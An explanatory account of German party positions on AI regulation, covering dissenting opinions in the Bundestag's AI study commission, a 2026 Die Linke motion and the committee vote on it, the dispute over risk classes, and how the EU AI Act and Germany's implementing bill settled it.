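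The motion's sponsors demanded a public register of the federal administration's AI applications, including their risk assessments. They considered AI highly problematic for discretionary decisions, for much the same reason as the study commission had. They were responding to a newer proposal from the *Sozialstaatskommission*, a commission on reforming the welfare state, to use AI for such decisions. Their demand on partly autonomous decisions lacks a verb in the advance version of the motion, so it is unclear whether they wanted to restrict such uses or end them.

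The economic argument is less convincing. The sponsors cited a newspaper article to call the promised productivity gains doubtful, but they also expected AI to have gigantic effects on work. Both can be true if companies cut jobs in the hope of gains, though the motion does not show that this is happening. The sponsors also wanted to limit new data centres, partly because they saw a speculative bubble without real demand, but they gave no figures to support this. The environmental reason for a limit does not depend on a bubble, because electricity use will also grow if demand is real and growing.

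Much of the motion opposed the European Commission's plans to relax the AI Act. The Commission wanted to delay the rules for high-risk systems by a year and extend some exemptions to companies with up to 749 employees. Lemke and colleagues replied that a system's danger does not depend on the size of the company that makes it, and that the danger would remain during the delay.

On 10 June 2026, the digital committee recommended rejecting the motion, as did the committees for economic affairs and for culture. In the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), the CDU/CSU thanked the government for supporting the European plans that Die Linke wanted to stop. The AfD said the motion would slow down competition, innovation and efficiency. The SPD did not dispute the motion's aims but argued that a bill already before parliament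 met the central ones and that developments in Europe had made the motion obsolete.

This time the Greens voted with Die Linke. They thought the motion focused very heavily on risks, but they considered those risks real and wanted the state to set an example with transparent systems. In 2023, when they were in government, the Greens had objected to Die Linke's demand to treat every foundation model as high-risk. By 2026 they were in opposition, and Die Linke had left that demand out of its motion.

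## What the Greens, CDU/CSU, SPD and FDP objected to and proposed

The Greens, the CDU/CSU, the SPD and the FDP all backed the commission's report. Their known dissents mostly concern how strictly lawmakers should regulate AI and the data it needs. The CDU/CSU and the FDP wanted fewer restrictions, while the SPD and the Greens wanted firmer rules. The sharpest dispute, over risk classes, divided the governing coalition, and the European Union (EU) has since settled it by law.

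Footnotes in the Bundestag's executive summary identify two of these groups' opinions. Members described three more in the plenary debate of 5 November 2020:

| Group | Subject | Passage contested | Who signed or contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | Which information AI shows to whom | Not specified in the debate | Described by Anna Christmann |
| CDU/CSU | Data and data protection | Executive summary, chapter 1; general report, section 5.7 | 8 members of parliament, 6 experts |
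| CDU/CSU | Society and media markets | Executive summary, chapter 6; media report, section 4.2.6 | 8 members of parliament, 4 experts |
| SPD | Regulation graded by risk | Not specified in the debate | Jan Kuhlen (expert), with the association D64 |
| FDP | Regulation in advance | Not specified in the debate | Described by Mario Brandenburg |

### The Greens on information and disinformation

Christmann told parliament that AI can determine who sees which information and disinformation on social media. She thought the situation in the United States, where votes were still being counted, showed how fragile democracy can be. She said that clear rules were needed and that the Greens had demanded them in a dissenting opinion, but she did not say what the rules should be. Given its subject, the opinion seems to belong to the media project group's report, which covers recommendation systems, social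 bots and hate speech.

The commission had already agreed on limits to the data used for political advertising. It also opposed the uncontrolled use of upload filters, which check posts before they appear, and wanted to reserve automatic deletion for content unacceptable in every conceivable context. But for the ordinary ranking of unpaid posts, the executive summary mainly recommends more research, for example on filter bubbles. A party that buys advertisements would therefore face binding limits, while a platform could still promote a false post because it attracts attention. The Greens were probably trying to close this gap.

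Someone has to decide what counts as disinformation, and Peter Felser of the AfD had just warned parliament about the suppression of unwelcome opinions. Lawmakers can partly avoid this problem by regulating how platforms rank posts instead of judging what the posts say. The EU later did some of this in the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to offer users recommendations that are not based on profiling.

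Hansjörg Durz of the CDU/CSU proposed milder measures in the Bundestag debate. He wanted publishers to label articles written by AI, and he wanted journalists and authorities to be able to recognise deepfakes, which are convincing fabricated recordings or images. These measures would help people judge what they see but would not change what platforms show them.

### What the Greens supported

Most of Christmann's speech was in favour of the report. She said the Greens had pushed for separate chapters on AI for climate protection and AI against the coronavirus, and the general report contains both. AI could make wind power more productive and reduce emissions from traffic. But it also uses a lot of energy, so she wanted efficient data centres that run on green electricity.

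The climate chapter, in the extracts that Schröder and Röspel reprint, has figures for both sides of this argument. Training a very large neural network once could emit more than 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about five times a car's lifetime emissions. The computers in a self-driving car needed about 2,500 watts at the time, or 10 to 20 per cent of the energy used for driving. The commission recommended transparency about the electricity and resources AI consumes over its life cycle, and binding rules for sustainable production and the recovery of raw materials. These recommendations are more demanding than the "Sustainable AI" brand in the executive summary, so the Greens had less reason to dissent on climate policy than on social media.

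On health, Christmann wanted medical data to be pooled and saw European data protection as an advantage in using this data to build trustworthy systems. The commission recommended that patients be able to release their data voluntarily and in stages, and to revoke that release. Daniela Kolbe, the commission's chair, said members had been extremely united on health.

Danyal Bayaz, the second Green speaker, criticised the state more than the report. He argued that Europe could become a "champion" in AI ethics only if it also became a champion in using AI, because those who build the technology set the norms that others must follow. He complained that politicians were making economic decisions almost blind during the pandemic, because data on insolvencies were more than six months old and the most recent tax data sometimes dated from 2014. He added that public authorities kept data in inconsistent,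 incomplete and poorly linked formats.

Bayaz concluded that Germany needed a good data strategy. His examples support this, but they are not really about AI. An authority could publish insolvency figures faster with ordinary software, and would need to do so before a learning system could help. The examples are also a weak argument for loosening data protection, because the delays he described came from how the state collects and organises its data.

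Both speeches continue the argument of a motion that the Greens put to the Bundestag in 2018 (printed paper 19/5667). The Greens warned that Germany could fall behind in AI. They rejected a "blind race" with the United States or China and wanted a separate European path that took account of social justice and fundamental rights. They saw a consistent legal framework as a precondition for using AI, not an obstacle to it. Christmann's call for clear rules on social media closely matches this view.

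In 2018 the Greens had stressed European independence, but Bayaz wanted the next technological "moonshot" to be a joint project with the United States, as German companies had contributed to the American moon landing. The two positions are compatible if Europe can build enough of the technology itself to be a useful partner.

### The CDU/CSU on data protection

Fourteen people signed the CDU/CSU's opinion on data, including all of the group's experts except Tina Klüwer. The expert Sebastian Wieczorek comes first in the list, before the members of parliament, so he may have led the drafting.

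The opinion is directed at the executive summary's chapter on data and at section 5.7 of the general report, which contains the recommendations on AI and law. Of the chapter's seven recommendations, only the one on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, draws on section 5.7. The commission wanted to keep the GDPR's fundamental principles and its balance between data protection and innovation. Where it is unclear how the law applies to AI, companies would follow codes of conduct and obtain certificates. Lawmakers would evaluate these voluntary commitments after five years and replace them with statutes if necessary.

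In the debate, Nadine Schön described the alternative as a move from *Datensparsamkeit*, the principle that organisations collect only the data they need, to *Datensorgfalt*, the careful handling of data. She also called for data pools and for data trustees, who would manage access to data on behalf of others. Schön said this approach would protect personal rights while meeting the economy's and society's need for AI, and that the CDU/CSU had argued for it in its dissenting opinion.

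Developers often do not know in advance which data will improve a learning system, so requiring them to collect little data can make it worse. But careful handling protects people only as long as the organisation remains careful, and nobody can steal or misuse data it never collected. Data pools and trustees are less controversial. Christmann also wanted medical data pools, and the commission recommended trust structures for sharing non-personal data.

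Elvan Korkmaz-Emre of the SPD answered the CDU/CSU in plenary without naming it. She said she was surprised that some dissenting opinions called for deleting data minimisation or purpose limitation, the rule that an organisation may not freely reuse data it collected for another purpose. She said that the GDPR protects people rather than data, and that the world had come to recognise it as a European achievement. The SPD and the Greens had already objected in the business project group to a passage that described data protection as an obstacle. The Bundestag could not have deleted either principle, because only the EU can change the GDPR.

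### The CDU/CSU on media markets and the digital tax

The second CDU/CSU opinion has 12 signatories. It contests the chapter "People and Society", which proposes a digital tax on the AI-based services of platforms and social media companies. The commission argued that recommendation systems strengthen these companies in the media market even if the companies produce no content of their own, and that the services give them a disproportionate share of advertising. It therefore considered a tax, alongside competition law, useful for preserving media diversity.

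The dissenting opinion was very probably directed at the digital tax, though the footnote does not mention it. Three of the chapter's seven recommendations come from the media project group. Two of these, on political advertising and upload filters, refer to other sections of the group's report. The digital tax is the only one of the three about media markets, the subject of the contested section 4.2.6. The opinion may also cover other recommendations in that section.

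Durz, who signed the opinion against a tax, looked to competition law in the debate to limit the power of the technology companies and did not mention a tax. This is consistent with the opinion, but it does not prove why the signatories opposed a tax.

The tax clearly appeals to publishers, who compete with platforms for the same advertisers. But platforms could pass the cost on to those advertisers, many of them small businesses, and a tax alone does not increase newspaper readership. Lawmakers would also have to separate AI-based services from the rest of a platform's business, which is difficult when AI selects almost everything a user sees. Competition law targets market power more directly, although proceedings against large companies can take years.

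### The SPD on work and the FDP on using AI

The only SPD opinion that members mentioned in the debate is about risk. On work, the SPD got much of what it wanted in the agreed text. A month before the report appeared, Röspel (2020) wrote in *Arbeit mit KI und trotz KI* that the effects on work and employment were the central issue. In the debate, he demanded that co-determination be expanded and strengthened. The commission was a little more cautious and wanted to develop the existing balance between the rights of employees and owners.

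Lothar Schröder's comparison of the report with the demands of the union ver.di shows where the agreed text fell short. Besides the two demands he marked as unmet, on part-time training and whistleblowers, he considered four only partly met:

- a fair distribution of work
- stronger social insurance, with contributions from platform operators
- a legal right to lifelong training
- a separate data protection law for employees

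Most of these six demands would have created a new legal entitlement or cost money. The commission agreed more easily on how employers should use AI than on what employees should be entitled to. However, these were the union's demands, and no speaker said the SPD had filed a dissenting opinion on them.

The FDP was more interested in getting AI into use. Daniela Kluckert proposed that every federal ministry choose ten AI applications, put them out to tender and introduce them. She said politicians often used ethical questions as an excuse for being slow to decide. Bayaz replied that ethics had rightly been a main subject of the commission. Kluckert's target would have given companies an early customer, but a fixed number might also have led a ministry to buy systems it did not need.

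### The dispute over risk classes

The Data Ethics Commission had recommended five risk levels in 2019. Systems on the lowest level would need no special rules. Those on the second would have to meet requirements such as transparency and a risk assessment, and those on the third might first need approval from an authority. The fourth level added continuous supervision, and systems on the fifth would be banned completely or in part.

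In the study commission, the SPD wanted graded rules of this kind. Korkmaz-Emre said that under the party's dissenting opinion, lawmakers would first have to consider what risk a use of AI poses to individuals and society, and only then define the requirements. AI that controls a car affects many other road users, and AI that selects the news can affect the political order. She considered it obvious that an Instagram filter and an autonomous weapon need different treatment. Röspel justified a graded approach with the precautionary principle, under which the state acts against a serious risk before the harm is certain. Petra Sitte of Die Linke agreed with them.

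The SPD wanted to set requirements gradually. Korkmaz-Emre proposed that lawmakers use evidence to work out the right level of regulation. This would require anyone using an algorithmic system to disclose it, because the state cannot assess the risks of systems it does not know about.

The CDU/CSU and the FDP opposed both risk classes and regulation in advance. Schön did not want finely divided classes and said regulation should depend on the context in which a system is used. Stefan Sauer, also of the CDU/CSU, feared that too many rules would weaken competitiveness and innovation.

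The two governing groups were closer than this suggests. Korkmaz-Emre's examples were all uses of AI, so she too was judging systems by context. They disagreed mainly about who should judge systems and when. With general classes, a company knows before it develops a system which duties it will face, and similar dangers are treated alike in every sector. If each sector's authorities decide, they can consider details that a general law misses, but people may be less well protected in sectors with weak supervision. The business project group had itself suggested an international classification of AI products, similar to energy labels on electrical appliances, to help consumers choose. It apparently objected less to using classes to inform consumers than to basing legal duties on them.

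Brandenburg went further, calling regulation in advance a form of anticipatory obedience. He argued that people can judge a technology only by using it, and that too few Germans had encountered AI for the public to form its own judgement. He also said Germany was not leading in many areas, and compared it to the last runner in a race demanding a speed limit for the others.

He was right that few companies used AI. In a study the commission cited, 75 per cent of those surveyed considered it irrelevant to their business. But his conclusion does not cover people who never choose to use a system. A job applicant rejected by an algorithm learns little from the experience and may not even know it happened. Röspel said many people he met feared that an algorithm would one day decide about them. The race comparison also leaves out that safety rules can be worth having even if they do not help anyone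 win.

The FDP kept to its position after the report. Its 2021 Bundestag motion, *Technologische Mündigkeit gewährleisten* ("Ensuring technological maturity"), demanded that the government carry out its AI strategy faster, with the right priorities and funding. Brandenburg had already used the word *Mündigkeit* for what people gain by using AI.

### The EU AI Act and the German law

The EU adopted the AI Act on 13 June 2024. The Act sets duties for high-risk systems, bans some practices, such as social scoring, and requires transparency in certain other cases, such as when people talk to a chatbot. Most other systems face few or no new duties. The EU thus chose categories set in advance, which the SPD and Die Linke had wanted and the CDU/CSU and the FDP had not.

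The Act's detailed rules reflect the CDU/CSU's argument about context. The Act defines many high-risk systems by their use, such as selecting job applicants or deciding on social benefits. Even in the listed fields, a provider can in some cases show that its system poses no significant risk. The separate rules for general-purpose models are an exception, because they apply to the model itself before anyone has chosen a use for it.

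An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, so Germany could not revisit the risk classes in its implementing law. It mainly had to decide who would enforce the rules. Philipp Hacker, in the Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*, approved of the government's aim to limit bureaucracy. He also thought it reasonable to give the Federal Network Agency as much responsibility as possible, so that companies have a single point of contact for the bans, the high-risk rules and the transparency duties. The European Commission remains responsible for general-purpose models.

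The study commission instead advised that the authorities already supervising each sector should do most of the enforcement. Dealing with one agency is simpler for a start-up that sells to hospitals and banks, but that agency needs expertise that the health and financial authorities already have.

The digital committee presented its report on the government's bill, printed paper 21/4594, to the Bundestag on 10 June 2026. The CDU/CSU and the SPD were governing together again, so the group that had opposed risk classes in 2020 was now jointly responsible for putting them into practice. The FDP had lost all its seats in the 2025 election, so it had no vote.

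The Greens had meanwhile submitted their own motion, printed paper 21/2349, led by Rebecca Lenhard, Konstantin von Notz and Jeanne Dillschneider. They wanted Germany to implement the AI Act faster, promote innovation and strengthen its digital sovereignty. According to the committee's report to the Bundestag, also dated 10 June, they considered the Act a pioneering legal framework for the whole world. They presented the Act as a way to make AI succeed, as they had presented regulation in their 2018 motion. The new motion failed. By then the government's bill had made the demand for faster implementation largely moot, but the Greens' aims for innovation and digital sovereignty went beyond deciding which authority enforces the Act.
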